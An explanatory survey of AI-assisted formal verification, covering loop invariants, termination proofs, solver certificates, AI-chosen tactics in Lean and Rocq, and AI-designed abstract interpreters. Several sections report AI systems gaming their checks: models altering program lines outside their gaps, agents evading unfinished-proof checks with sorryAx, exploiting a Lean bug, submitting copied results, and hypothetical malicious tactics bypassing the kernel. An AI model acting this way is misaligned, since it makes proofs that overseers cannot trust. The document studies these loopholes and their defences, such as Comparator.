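The verifier returns "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive" for each query, and Quokka combines the two results into a verdict. If the second query refutes the target, the program is faulty even if the guess is false, because a false guess can only stop some runs early, which cannot create a violation. If the first query proves the guess and the second proves the target, the verdict is "proved". In all other cases it is "inconclusive".

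Suppose the model proposes 0 = 1 as an invariant. Every run that reaches the loop then stops there, so the second query may well prove the target. But the first query cannot prove 0 = 1 if any run reaches the loop, so Quokka returns "inconclusive". When both queries succeed, the guess holds in every run, so no run is stopped for violating it, and the target holds for the original program. Wei and colleagues' proof of this assumes that the verifier is sound but assumes nothing about the model.

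### What models can prove

Early language models were useful mainly as a supplement to existing tools. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2023) presented Loopy, which filters a model's guessed invariants with the deletion procedure from Houdini. Loopy verified 398 of 469 programs, while Ultimate, a verifier that uses no language model, verified 430. But Loopy verified 31 programs that Ultimate could not. One of them moves a number n from x to y one unit at a time, and needs only the invariant x + y = n.

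*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, November 2025) reports tests of models that were already old by then, chiefly GPT-4o and Mistral-large, on 210 problems with 50 guesses allowed for each. GPT-4o solved 40 percent without special instructions and 49 percent with a guide to the task. Worked examples raised the best result to 76 percent, and adding the guide to the examples raised it to 78 percent. The models were much worse at repairing a failed invariant, succeeding at most 16 percent of the time. When asked for a formula that met only one of the three conditions, GPT-4o succeeded on 45 percent of problems for the condition at the loop's start, 40 percent for the one at its exit, and only 15 percent for the one about the effect of a single pass.

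Models trained to reason at length did far better on a different, older set of 133 small C programs. Bharti and colleagues combined OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini with Z3, and each model solved every program. The largest, o1, needed only one guess per program.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) also improved the feedback given to the model. Their tool LORIS, described in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, checks the steps of the model's own argument. In their example, a variable a starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 on each of m passes, so it must end between −m and m. The model's first invariant lacked an upper limit on the loop counter j. LORIS then prompted the model to prove that its invariant was sufficient. The model wrote that j > m when the loop ends and that j must therefore be m + 1. LORIS used a second prompt to have a model translate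 this step into a formula, and an SMT solver refuted it, since j > m also allows m + 2. LORIS reported the faulty step, and the model added the missing limit.

The translation into formulas is unreliable. Li, Yan and colleagues inspected 108 translated steps and judged 90 of them faithful. The other 18 could mislead the model about where it went wrong. But they could not make LORIS accept a false invariant, because Frama-C, a verifier for C programs, checks every invariant separately.

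Programs with several loops are harder. *InvWeaver* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier tools failed even on bubble sort, in which an inner loop moves each new item back to its place among the items already sorted. The tools found inner-loop invariants that were true but too weak for the outer loop's proof. They missed, for example, that no item before the moving item's position is greater than any item after it. The InvWeaver tool works out what each loop's proof needs from the neighbouring loops and includes this in the prompt.

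| Study | Problems | Solved | Comparison in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti and colleagues, with o1 | 133 small C programs | 133 | LEMUR with GPT-4: 107 |
| Fan and colleagues | 367 with linear arithmetic | 349 | Best tool without a language model: 263 |
| Fan and colleagues | 50 with nonlinear arithmetic | 47 | Best tool without a language model: 20 |
| Li, Yan and colleagues, with GPT-4.1 | 460 C programs | 445 | LaM4Inv, which also uses a language model: 414 |
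| Wu and colleagues | 82 with several loops | 72 | Strongest earlier tool: 40 |

LimICE can solve most of these problems without a very large model. With a model of 7 billion parameters, it still solved 326 of the 367 linear problems, but only 32 of the 50 nonlinear ones.

The benchmarks cover a small part of programming. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes most of its test programs as single loops over whole numbers, and it leaves out concurrency, floating-point arithmetic and data structures that a program allocates as it runs. Many of the benchmark programs are also public, so models may have seen them in training. If they have, the success rates would be a poor guide to performance on new programs, but an invariant recalled from training data still has to pass the same checks.

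### Correct invariants that do not help

Any condition that is always true is a correct invariant, so the number of correct invariants can exaggerate a model's usefulness. Wei and colleagues therefore measured how much the models' guesses helped UAutomizer, a leading verifier that can find invariants itself. They tested nine models on 866 programs from an international competition for verification software. GPT-5.2 did best, with 710 verified invariants. With a limit of 60 seconds per program, its guesses let UAutomizer solve 21 programs that it couldn't solve alone, but with a limit of 500 seconds, the gain was one program.

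On these programs, the model mostly helped UAutomizer reach results sooner. Trying eight guesses per program and keeping the one that gave the fastest proof raised the gain to 25 programs within 60 seconds and 3 within 500. The models were more useful on a separate set of hard programs that UAutomizer could not solve alone in ten minutes. With GPT-5.2, Quokka solved 24 of these and an upgraded LEMUR solved 20.

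Wei and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which the verifier ran out of time. Only seven of the invariants were wrong. In 19 cases the model had repeated the target as its invariant, and in four more it had nearly done so. Nine invariants were trivial, such as simple limits on a variable. Five were strong but led to queries that were too hard, and in the other six cases the target itself was false.

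The form of an invariant can also affect how fast verification runs. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model rewrote a long list of cases as one compact range, and verification became 3.47 times as fast. The paper uses such simplified invariants to train small models.

### Proving that loops end

To prove that the summing loop ends, a verifier needs a ranking function, a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. Here n − i works because it is at least 1 whenever a pass begins, and each pass reduces it by 1.

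*LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* (2026) presents LIFT, which prompts a model for an upper limit on the number of passes through a loop and then formally checks that limit. LIFT proved that 152 of 171 programs end. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) later compared LIFT with their own system, RAINFALL, using a different model and budget from the first study. LIFT solved 140 of 170 programs, while RAINFALL, which prompts for the ranking function itself, solved 161. On a larger set of 358 programs, RAINFALL solved 333 and UAutomizer solved 283.

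One example is a loop that runs while x > 0. Each pass subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. If y starts out negative, x grows at first, so x alone is not a ranking function, and no other single linear expression is either. RAINFALL finds a ranking function with two phases, −y and then x. While y is zero or negative, −y falls by 1 on each pass. Once y is positive, x falls on each pass until the loop ends. Older methods usually search for such functions within fixed templates, whereas a language model can choose the number of phases and the form of each expression.

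### When the model changes the question

RAINFALL inserts four gaps into a program and instructs the model to fill only those, but the model sometimes changes other lines. In Li, Hu and colleagues' illustration, the model replaces the instruction that subtracts y from x with one that subtracts 1. The ranking function x is correct for the altered program, and a sound verifier would accept it, but this proves nothing about the original program.

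RAINFALL first checks that the code outside the gaps matches the original. It then checks for missing assertions. Suppose the model proposes the ranking function "−y, then x" but omits the assertion that x falls in the second phase. The remaining assertions are true, but they are also true of a similar loop that never ends, so they don't prove termination. After these two checks, UAutomizer tests whether the assertions hold.

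On 170 programs, the three checks caught 3 altered programs, 16 incomplete sets of assertions and 5 false ones. The verifier itself might have missed the first two kinds, which made up 19 of the 24 errors, because it checks only the program and assertions it receives. Li, Hu and colleagues say that RAINFALL would be unsound if any one of the checks were removed.

An invariant can also change the program if it is written as ordinary code. In C, `x == 3` tests whether `x` equals 3, but `x = 3` sets `x` to 3, so a model that omits an equals sign can alter the program. Quokka rejects guesses that contain assignments or instructions that increase or decrease a variable. RAINFALL allows only expressions that cannot change the program's variables.

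The way a verifier reports its results can also lead to a bad proof being accepted. Li, Yan and colleagues note that Frama-C treats each condition as a separate problem and assumes its premises, whether or not it has proved them. Suppose a model proposes 2s = n(n+1), the specification itself, as the invariant of the summing loop. The exit condition then holds trivially, but the condition at the start fails, since s is 0 there and n may be 5. A program that checks only Frama-C's verdict on the final assertion would accept this proof even if the loop computed the wrong sum. LORIS avoids this mistake by requiring all the conditions to pass. The `assume` statement in Verus carries the same danger.

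All of these leaks are in the software that connects the model to the verifier. People make these mistakes too, but a system that makes many unsupervised attempts and keeps whatever the verifier accepts will keep any faulty ones that get through. The remedies take little computation, because comparing two programs line by line or searching for a forbidden statement needs no theorem proving.

### Errors in translators and solvers

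Mistakes in translating programs into formulas caused eight reported soundness bugs in three verifiers, according to *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)* (2026). VerCors represented two integer sizes, `int` and `short`, by the same type. Nagini, which verifies Python programs, did not carry through changes to class variables. Prusti, a verifier for Rust, mishandled calls that pass the same shared reference twice. In each case, a valid proof about the formulas might not hold for the program. The paper sets out requirements for a sound translation, and checking them could have exposed these bugs. The eight reports do not show how common such mistakes are, and none concerns Dafny or Verus.

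Researchers have tested the solvers more systematically by feeding them large numbers of generated formulas. *Once4All* (2025) used language models to write the generators and found four soundness bugs, three in Z3 and one in cvc5, another widely used solver. Among the Z3 bugs of all kinds that it found, three had gone unnoticed for more than six years. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes a six-month campaign that reported 20 bugs each in Z3 and cvc5.

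These counts overstate the danger to verification. A soundness bug can produce a wrong "satisfiable" or a wrong "unsatisfiable", and only a wrong "unsatisfiable" lets a false proof through. The Z3 soundness bug that *Typed Template Fuzzing* shows in detail is a wrong "satisfiable", which would make a verifier reject a correct program. The formula that triggered it mixed whole numbers with cosines, which few programs would produce. But Philipp's earlier finding that four solvers had wrongly returned "unsatisfiable" shows that the dangerous kind also occurs.

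### How much solver certificates help

Philipp explains that the certificate for an SMT solver's answer has to justify every step where the solver rewrites the formula, replaces general statements with particular instances, or adds facts from arithmetic and other theories.

Solvers can write their proofs in several certificate formats. cvc5 can use Alethe, which the checker Carcara can read, or the newer CPC, which covers more theories. Z3 has its own format, but it omits details and does not cover everything Z3 can do. Verifiers make little use of any of these formats. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) state in *Sundance* that program verifiers do not check the proofs that solvers produce.

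One reason is that producing proofs takes extra computation. Shah and colleagues ran Z3 on queries from finished verification projects, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. Z3 solved 98.0 percent of 11,674 queries from Dafny without producing proofs and 66.5 percent when producing them. The drop was much smaller on 4,086 queries from Verus, from 99.8 to 97.7 percent, and there was almost no drop on queries from F\*, a third verifier.

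Sundance is a solver designed to make certificates easy to produce. It has 13,612 lines of code, compared with 519,367 for Z3 and 358,294 for cvc5, because it supports only the kinds of formula that verifiers use most. Its parts communicate only by adding short logical statements to a shared list, so the certificate is little more than a record of that list. Sundance produces a certificate whenever it returns "unsatisfiable". Shah and colleagues checked every certificate from their tests, and all the checks succeeded except one, which ran out of time.

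This approach leaves some programs unproved. Sundance solved 90.2 percent of those Verus queries, 73.7 percent of the Dafny queries and 56.7 percent of the F\* queries. The comparison favours Z3, since the developers had adjusted these projects until Z3 could verify them. The checker still requires some trust in solvers, because it can use other SMT solvers to confirm individual steps that involve arithmetic or other theories. Those steps are much smaller than the original query, and an error would go undetected only if the second solver made a mistake at the same step as the first.

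A certificate covers only the formula that the solver received, so neither Alethe nor any other format protects against a bad translation of the program into that formula. In Shah and colleagues' example, a Verus function finds an upper limit for a list of numbers. The query about its invariant takes about 25 lines in simplified form, but the real query has about 6,000 because Verus adds a long list of axioms about vectors and other standard data. If two of those axioms contradicted each other, the solver could prove anything from them, and the certificate would still be valid.

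Another approach uses the solver's answer only as a preliminary test. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes both a program and its invariants. Random tests, an SMT solver and a review by a language model filter out bad invariants, and a later stage proves the remaining conditions in Lean. In rare cases, an invariant passes the filters but turns out to be too weak.

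### What human choice still contributes

Of the four jobs that human choice may have done, securing soundness is the one for which it is most clearly unnecessary with loop invariants, as long as the model supplies only a guess at the invariant. This condition is why RAINFALL's comparison with the original program matters more than the quality of the model.

Limits on guesses and time can now also keep the search bounded without a person. These limits can be tight, and RAINFALL used at most six prompts per program. But they don't make the outcome predictable. Li, Yan and colleagues ran LORIS five times on each program. With GPT-4.1, it solved 445 of the 460 programs at least once, but only 93.1 percent of all runs succeeded, so some programs passed in one run and failed in another. Fixed templates were more predictable, although even then, renaming a variable could be enough to make a solver's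 proof fail.

How readable a model's output is depends on the loop. Bharti and colleagues found that their models wrote short, readable invariants, such as 0 ≤ x ≤ n. Output for harder loops can be obscure. For example, the second phase of one of RAINFALL's ranking functions equals 2, 1 or 0, depending on a combination of six inequalities in four variables. A verifier can check this easily, but a programmer who has to change the loop later will learn little from it.

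The evidence is weakest on whether a checker's inputs stay ordinary. Most of the invariants in these experiments are short formulas about whole numbers, and recent systems need only a few guesses, so a solver has few chances to fail in an unusual way. The risk grows with the number of guesses, and Sundance's nearly perfect record comes from finished projects, not from a model's search through thousands of candidates. For such a search, checking a certificate for the final proof is safer than assuming the formulas will be familiar.

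## What changes when a learned system chooses the tactics in Lean and Rocq?

When a learned system chooses the tactics, the kernel of Lean or Rocq still checks proofs in the same way. But the people who run the check can no longer assume that a proof's author is honest, as they do in everyday use of Lean. The Lean Language Reference puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same class as proofs written to mislead.

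How much could go wrong depends on what the system is allowed to write.

| What the AI system writes | Example | How it could get a false or misleading result |
|---|---|---|
| The next tactic, chosen from those that people wrote | `induction n` | Choose a tactic that relies on more than the kernel |
| A whole proof script, with new lemmas | A file that proves three lemmas and then the theorem | Add an axiom, or change a definition that the theorem uses |
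| A new tactic | A program that runs inside Lean while it builds the proof | Run code that bypasses the kernel or alters other files |

In practice, an agent that can write a whole Lean file can also write tactics, because the same file can contain both.

### Choosing the next tactic

One example is the goal 0 + n = n, where n is any whole number from 0 up. Lean defines addition by two rules: a + 0 is a, and a + (k+1) is (a+k) + 1. The first rule gives n + 0 = n immediately, but neither rule directly gives the value of 0 + n when n is unknown.

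A tactic selector receives the proof state (the current goal and the available assumptions) and returns a ranked list of tactics. Suppose it returns the following list (the scores are made up).

| Tactic | Score | Result in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| `rfl` | 0.5 | Error, because the two sides don't compute to the same expression |
| `induction n` | 0.3 | Two new goals: 0 + 0 = 0, and 0 + (k+1) = k+1 assuming 0 + k = k |
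| `exact Nat.zero_add n` | 0.1 | Finished, because the library already contains this theorem |

The search program tries `rfl`, gets an error and moves on to `induction n`. It then sends each of the two new goals to the selector. The attempts form a tree. Each goal needs only one tactic that works, but the program must prove every new goal the tactic creates. If one branch gets stuck, the program returns to an earlier goal and tries something else. Many systems also train a model to estimate which goals are provable, so the search spends its time on those.

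TacticToe, from 2017, was an early system that learned to choose tactics in the proof assistant HOL4. It compared the current goal with goals in existing proofs and suggested the tactics that people had used on the most similar ones. Tactician brought a similar method to Coq in 2020 and learned from users' proofs as they wrote them. Graph2Tac, a neural network for Coq from 2024, represents a goal and the definitions it depends on as a graph, so it can work with definitions added after its training.

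OpenAI's GPT-f, from 2020, used a language model to write each proof step as text, so it wasn't limited to a fixed list of expressions. It worked in Metamath, a system without tactics, where each step applies an earlier theorem with specified substitutions. Meta's HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS), from 2022, worked with both Metamath and Lean and kept training its models on the results of its own searches.

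DeepMind's AlphaProof adapted the design of the company's program for chess, Go and shogi. People had written too few statements in Lean to train it, so the researchers trained a Gemini model to translate mathematical statements from ordinary language. This produced about 80 million statements, according to *DeepMind’s latest*. Some translations were wrong, but they could still be useful exercises because Lean can check proofs of them just as well. In 2024, AlphaProof became the first AI system to reach the standard of a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with formally verified proofs, according to Tan (2026) in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*.

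### What reaches the kernel

The search above can find two different proofs:

```
theorem by_induction (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih

theorem by_lookup (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  exact Nat.zero_add n
```

In the first proof, `ih` is the assumption 0 + k = k, and `congrArg Nat.succ` adds 1 to both sides of it. Lean runs the tactics and produces these two proof terms, shown here in simplified form:

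```
Nat.rec (Eq.refl 0) (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih) n
Nat.zero_add n
```

The kernel receives the theorem's name, its statement and one of these terms. To check the first term, it works through three parts:

- `Eq.refl 0` proves that 0 equals itself. The kernel computes 0 + 0, gets 0, and accepts this as a proof of 0 + 0 = 0.
- For any k, the second part turns a proof of 0 + k = k into a proof of (0+k) + 1 = k + 1. By the second rule of addition, this is the same as 0 + (k+1) = k+1.
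- `Nat.rec` is Lean's built-in rule of induction. The kernel checks that the two parts have the form that the rule requires and that the result is the stated theorem.

For the second term, the kernel only has to check that `Nat.zero_add`, a theorem it has already accepted, gives the stated equation when applied to `n`.

Neither term contains the scores, the failed attempt with `rfl`, or the word `induction`, and someone could have typed either term by hand without using any tactics. The kernel therefore cannot treat a model's choice differently from a person's.

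Like the Equational Theories Project, newer work can use untrusted search programs because a proof checker verifies their results. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) searches for infinite algebraic counterexamples and counts a result only once Lean has accepted it, even if the Python program that generated the proof has already marked it as valid. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) applies the same kernel and axiom checks to proofs written by a model and proofs produced from a template.

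Rocq also turns tactics into terms for a kernel to check. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Rocq's kernel, unlike Lean's, contains a trusted check that recursive definitions terminate. Lean reduces recursion to basic rules such as `Nat.rec` before a definition reaches the kernel. A model that writes unusual recursive functions in Rocq therefore exercises trusted code that has no counterpart in Lean's kernel. One of the long-lived Coq errors described earlier was in the termination check.

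### From single steps to whole projects

Many recent systems write a complete proof script, compile it and use Lean's error messages to revise it. Some also make many attempts. Tan reports that Goedel-Prover tried up to 25,600 candidate proofs for its hardest problems. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88 percent of PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics competition, and Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover later reached 99.4 percent.

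Such scores are a poor guide to everyday work in Lean, where a proof often depends on definitions that exist only in one project. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) therefore collected 5,663 unfinished goals from 78 active Lean projects, each with `sorry` written where a proof should be. It tested systems on 1,000 of the most recent goals. A system could fill in the missing proof but could not add separate lemmas or import other files.

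| Method | Goals solved |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of tactics, without a language model | 8.4% |
| Best language model, one attempt | 11.0% |
| Best language models, 32 separate attempts | 20.5% |
| Gemini Flash 3, up to 16 attempts with error messages | 27.9% |
| Gemini Flash 3, with error messages and library search | 30.3% |
| All methods combined | 35.7% |

On a single attempt, the best model did only slightly better than the fixed tactics. Error messages helped more than extra attempts did. The fixed tactics also solved some goals that no language model solved.

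These models date from late 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some unfinished goals may be false. Goals from teaching materials were easier than those from projects that formalise research mathematics, partly because some teaching exercises already had proofs in Lean's library.

How a program organises the search also matters. Tan built a system that splits a Lean problem into smaller goals, works on each one and revises failed proofs. On a small pilot set of programming problems, it raised the success rate from 46.2 to 69.2 percent without changing the underlying model. On a larger set, a version of the method solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved problems.

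By the second half of 2026, agents were writing most of the proofs in some large projects. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes a development with 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of cryptographic Rust code, or about 14 lines of Lean per line of Rust. Tan gives 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code as a common range in published projects. Ho and colleagues developed tactics and libraries to simplify reasoning about Rust, and agents wrote the proofs without supervision. The agents also helped formalise cryptographic standards, but that work still needed expert design and review.

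### AlphaProof Code and Signal

In November 2026, DeepMind introduced AlphaProof Code, a system of agents that write Lean proofs about software. Its first public test was the encryption in the messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes proofs that extend down to individual machine instructions. These proofs are about the compiled program, so they do not require trust in the compiler that produced it.

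The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in four weeks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that these proofs depend on about 26,000 trusted lines, which state the security properties and describe what the processor's instructions do. That is about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line.

The result covers a small command-line program, linked to Signal's main library, that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. The proofs do not cover the whole library or key generation. Under stated assumptions about the underlying cryptography, they establish that messages are confidential and authentic, that old messages stay secret if current keys leak, and that a conversation can become secure again after a temporary leak.

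DeepMind's researchers also reintroduced two old bugs into test versions of the program. AlphaProof Code produced machine-checked proofs that each faulty version violated a security theorem. These proofs are better evidence than a failure to verify the faulty versions, because a search can also fail on a correct program.

AI Founders' *Agenti DeepMindu napsali 6,5 milionu řádků důkazů pro Signal* (2026), a Czech article, reports that the agents' system prohibits both `sorry` and `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code, and replays every proof in a clean environment.

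*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind's account, in which agents audited the proof and selected about 1 percent of the codebase for human review. People also reviewed the specifications, and Lean checked the rest automatically. Lean's kernel can confirm that each proof is valid, but not that the agents selected the right code for people to review.

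### Tactics that rely on the compiler

A system that chooses only among existing tactics can still enlarge the trusted base by choosing `native_decide`. This tactic works on statements that a procedure can test, such as 1 + 1 = 2 or the claim that a particular number is prime. The ordinary tactic `decide` produces a term that makes the kernel run the procedure. `native_decide` instead runs the procedure as compiled code outside the kernel, which is faster, and records the answer as an axiom.

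Users then have to trust Lean's compiler, the C++ code that supports compiled programs as they run, and, by default, LLVM, a separate system that generates the machine code. If the procedure uses code written outside Lean, they have to trust that code too.

They also have to trust certain annotations in libraries. Lean lets a programmer attach a faster version of a function for compiled programs, while the kernel keeps using the original definition. Suppose a library defines f as 0, but its faster version returns 1. The tactic `rfl` can prove f = 0, and `native_decide` can prove f = 1. Together they give 0 = 1, from which Lean can prove anything. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that mismatched replacements and bugs in generating machine code have both led to proofs of a contradiction.

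The command that lists a theorem's axioms shows whether the theorem depends on `native_decide`. Up to version 4.28, Lean reported one general axiom for all such computations. Since version 4.29, the tactic has introduced a separate axiom for each computation, so readers can see which answers a theorem relies on. A checker that looked only for the old axiom would miss the new ones. Permitting only Lean's three standard axioms is safer because it excludes native computation in every version.

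The rule also excludes some useful proofs. The tactic `bv_decide`, which proves facts about binary numbers of a fixed length, relies on compiled code too. The Lean Language Reference describes it as generally trustworthy, because the code it runs is fixed and Lean's developers have examined it. But an independent checker can't repeat the computation, because it has no access to Lean's compiler. Rocq users face a similar choice, since `native_compute` uses the OCaml compiler to speed up calculations.

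### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

An AI system can write a new tactic in two lines:

```
macro "try_three" : tactic =>
  `(tactic| first | rfl | simp | omega)
```

This tactic tries three existing ones in order and stops at the first that works. The kernel still checks the resulting term, as it does for any tactic. Because of this check, even complex, compiled tactics need not be trusted, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*.

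Lean tactics are programs that can do anything the operating system permits, but the argument assumes that a tactic only helps to build a term. A malicious tactic could use Lean's low-level functions to add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. It could also change Lean's notation so that a theorem no longer means what it appears to mean, or alter files on the computer. The list of axioms won't reliably expose such tricks, because the code that prints it runs in the same compromised session.

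AI systems have already gotten around weaker checks. In Letson and colleagues' tests, agents evaded the check for unfinished proofs by using `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs attributed to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on a bug in Lean's front end, which the developers have since fixed. Training that rewards whatever the checker accepts also rewards the use of loopholes.

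Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, separates the untrusted code from the final check. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the AI system submits a file with the same theorem and a proof. Lean's *Comparator* describes the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

1. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox that limits what its code can change, and exports the result. It does not load Lean's compiled files directly, because a malicious one could attack the checker's memory.
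2. It compares the two theorem statements and every definition they depend on. If the submission has redefined "prime number" to make the theorem easier, the comparison fails.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms. With the three standard ones, this excludes `sorry`, `native_decide` and any axiom that the AI system added.
4. It replays the submission through Lean's kernel, which exposes any theorem that a tactic added without a check. The user can also run nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

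Users must not compile the submission themselves before running Comparator, because the submission's code could change the trusted file and make Comparator check a different theorem.

The procedure lets the AI system find its proof in any way, including by writing its own lemmas and tactics, as long as the finished proof passes. In the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), a user described a website that checked AI-written proofs by searching for 19 forbidden words, such as `sorry`, and listing the axioms. Johan Commelin, a mathematician who works on Lean's library, replied that Comparator was the recommended method for such proofs.

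Researchers also use Comparator to test AI systems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) accepts a proof of a conjecture only if the proof passes Comparator, and notes that an agent could otherwise modify its own copy of Lean, the library or the statement. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test with conjectures about integer sequences, uses a similar program called SafeVerify. It compiles each proof in a separate container with a clean copy of Lean, because the agents can run commands in their own copy.

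Strict checking is slow. *AXLE* (2026) reports that Comparator took a median of 95.7 seconds per request on 1,000 requests from real use, while a lighter checker took less than one second. The lighter checker does not replay the proof and assumes that every theorem went through the kernel in the usual way. A system that tests thousands of candidates could use the fast check during its search and run Comparator only on the proof it keeps. That would protect the final theorem, but a system that also learns from the candidates could still learn to exploit gaps in the fast check.

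Comparator can't fully check a submission when the AI system has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose the task is to replace X with "true" or "false" and prove that a conjecture is equivalent to X. The system could define X as the conjecture itself and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept the proof, although it doesn't show whether the conjecture is true. Comparator's documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a submission supplies a definition.

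### New strategies or familiar ones?

Every proof that uses existing tactics recombines human work to some extent, but a system can do something new with those tactics by finding a useful lemma or constructing an object that nobody had thought of.

Letson and colleagues give an example of construction from a project on Brownian motion, a type of random movement. The task was to show that if a path is continuous from the right and has a limit from the left at every time, then so does its squared length. One agent looked for a library theorem that would finish the proof and cited one that did not exist. A version of the same model without library search used the definition directly. It took the path's left-hand limit l and supplied the squared length of l as the new limit.

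That proof was new to the project, but it used the standard idea that if a quantity approaches a limit, its squared length approaches the squared length of that limit. Another task was about whether a function has a well-defined integral. The agent with library search and the fixed tactics both succeeded by finding the right theorem in the library, while language models without search failed to reconstruct the argument.

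Some large projects also started from human proofs. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert, a verified C compiler developed in Coq, to Lean in six weeks. Such a port can require many new tactics and lemmas, but people had already worked out why the compiler is correct. AI Founders reports that the work on Signal also built on an earlier formal verification. The size of these projects is therefore weak evidence that the agents invented the main ideas.

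Solving an open problem is better evidence of invention, because there is no known proof to copy. Tan reports that Harmonic's Aristotle solved long-standing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But a new proof can consist of familiar techniques in an unfamiliar order, and judging how original it is takes a mathematician who knows the field.

Success rates alone can't show what changes when a learned system chooses the tactics, because agents sometimes find existing answers. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, a model with access to the project's files found the best solution from an earlier run and submitted it as its own proposal. The researchers then hid the earlier results from later runs. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) warns that leaked information can invalidate overall scores. A kernel can't detect such copying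 because a copied proof is as valid as an original one.

The evidence so far suggests that learned systems mostly recombine techniques that people developed, but can also construct new lemmas and sometimes solve open problems. A proof's originality does not affect whether the kernel should accept it, but it matters more for understanding the proof. Someone puzzled by a proof ported from a human original can consult that original, whereas a new proof may come with no explanation except its Lean code.

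## Can abstract interpreters designed by AI be trusted?

People can trust an abstract interpreter designed by AI if a separate tool proves its abstract transformers sound or checks each of its results. Most analysers have neither safeguard, so they are harder to trust than AI-generated loop invariants or tactics. A solver checks a proposed invariant before anything relies on it, and Lean's kernel checks every finished proof. An ordinary analyser applies its transformers and reports the outcome, so one unsound transformer can make the result wrong for any program whose analysis uses it.

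### One wrong rule

Suppose an AI system has to write the transformer that takes a number's range and returns a range containing its square. An obvious rule is to square both ends and put the results in order. This correctly turns both [2, 3] and [−3, −2] into [4, 9]. But it turns [−2, 1] into [1, 4], which is wrong because the number could be 0, and its square would fall outside that range.

The analyser has now "proved" that x² ≥ 1 whenever x is between −2 and 1. In the following program, the array `a` has positions 0 to 99.

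```
if -2 <= x and x <= 1:
    y := x * x
    if y < 1:
        a[200] := 5
```

When x is 0, the program writes outside the array. But the analyser has computed that y is at least 1, so it treats the last line as unreachable and doesn't check it. It reports that the program is safe, and nothing in the report points to the squaring rule.

The general condition for soundness uses three symbols. An abstract element z is one description in the domain, such as the range [−2, 1], and γ(z) is the set of all states that z covers. F is the real operation, applied to every state in a set, and F# is the transformer. The transformer is sound if

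F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z)) for every abstract element z.

The new description must cover everything that the real operation can produce. If x is a whole number, γ([−2, 1]) is {−2, −1, 0, 1}, and squaring gives {0, 1, 4}. The faulty rule's answer, [1, 4], covers {1, 2, 3, 4} and misses 0. A correct rule returns [0, 4], because the lower end must be 0 whenever the original range contains 0. The extra values 2 and 3 may cause a false alarm, but they can't make the analysis miss an error.

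The words "for every" matter because the faulty rule is right for infinitely many ranges. Tests that use only positive or only negative ranges would never expose the fault.

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes static analysis by abstract interpretation as sound by construction, so users have to trust only the mathematical account of what programs do. That is true if the designers derive every abstract transformer from this account without a mistake, but in practice they make mistakes. In *Synthesizing Abstract Transformers* (2021), Kalita, Muduli and colleagues generated replacements for the transformers in two existing analysers and found that four of the originals were unsound.

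Compilers also contain such analyses and use the results to simplify programs. In the example above, a compiler with the faulty rule could delete the test `y < 1` and the line after it, changing what the program does. *Nice to Meet You* (Peng, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that unsound transformers have caused two widely used compilers, LLVM and GCC, to produce wrong machine code. Transformers written by people can therefore be unsound too.

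### Transformers written by a language model

In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) used language models to write abstract transformers and a solver to check them. They worked on verifying neural networks, which they considered easier than verifying ordinary programs because the descriptions involved are bounded.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons, many of which apply a simple activation function to their input. To verify an image classifier, an analyser starts with a range for each pixel and works out what every later neuron can produce. If the correct label scores highest for every output the analysis allows, no change to the image within those ranges can alter the label.

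The analysers in this study mainly used a domain called DeepPoly, which gives each neuron four bounds. The neuron's value must lie between two numbers, l and u, and also between L and U, which are linear expressions in the values of earlier neurons. Each activation function needs its own transformer to compute the four new bounds from the old ones.

The search for a transformer works as follows:

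1. A language model receives a description of the operation and the domain, two worked examples and the grammar of ConstraintFlow, a small language for writing such transformers as equations. It returns several candidates.
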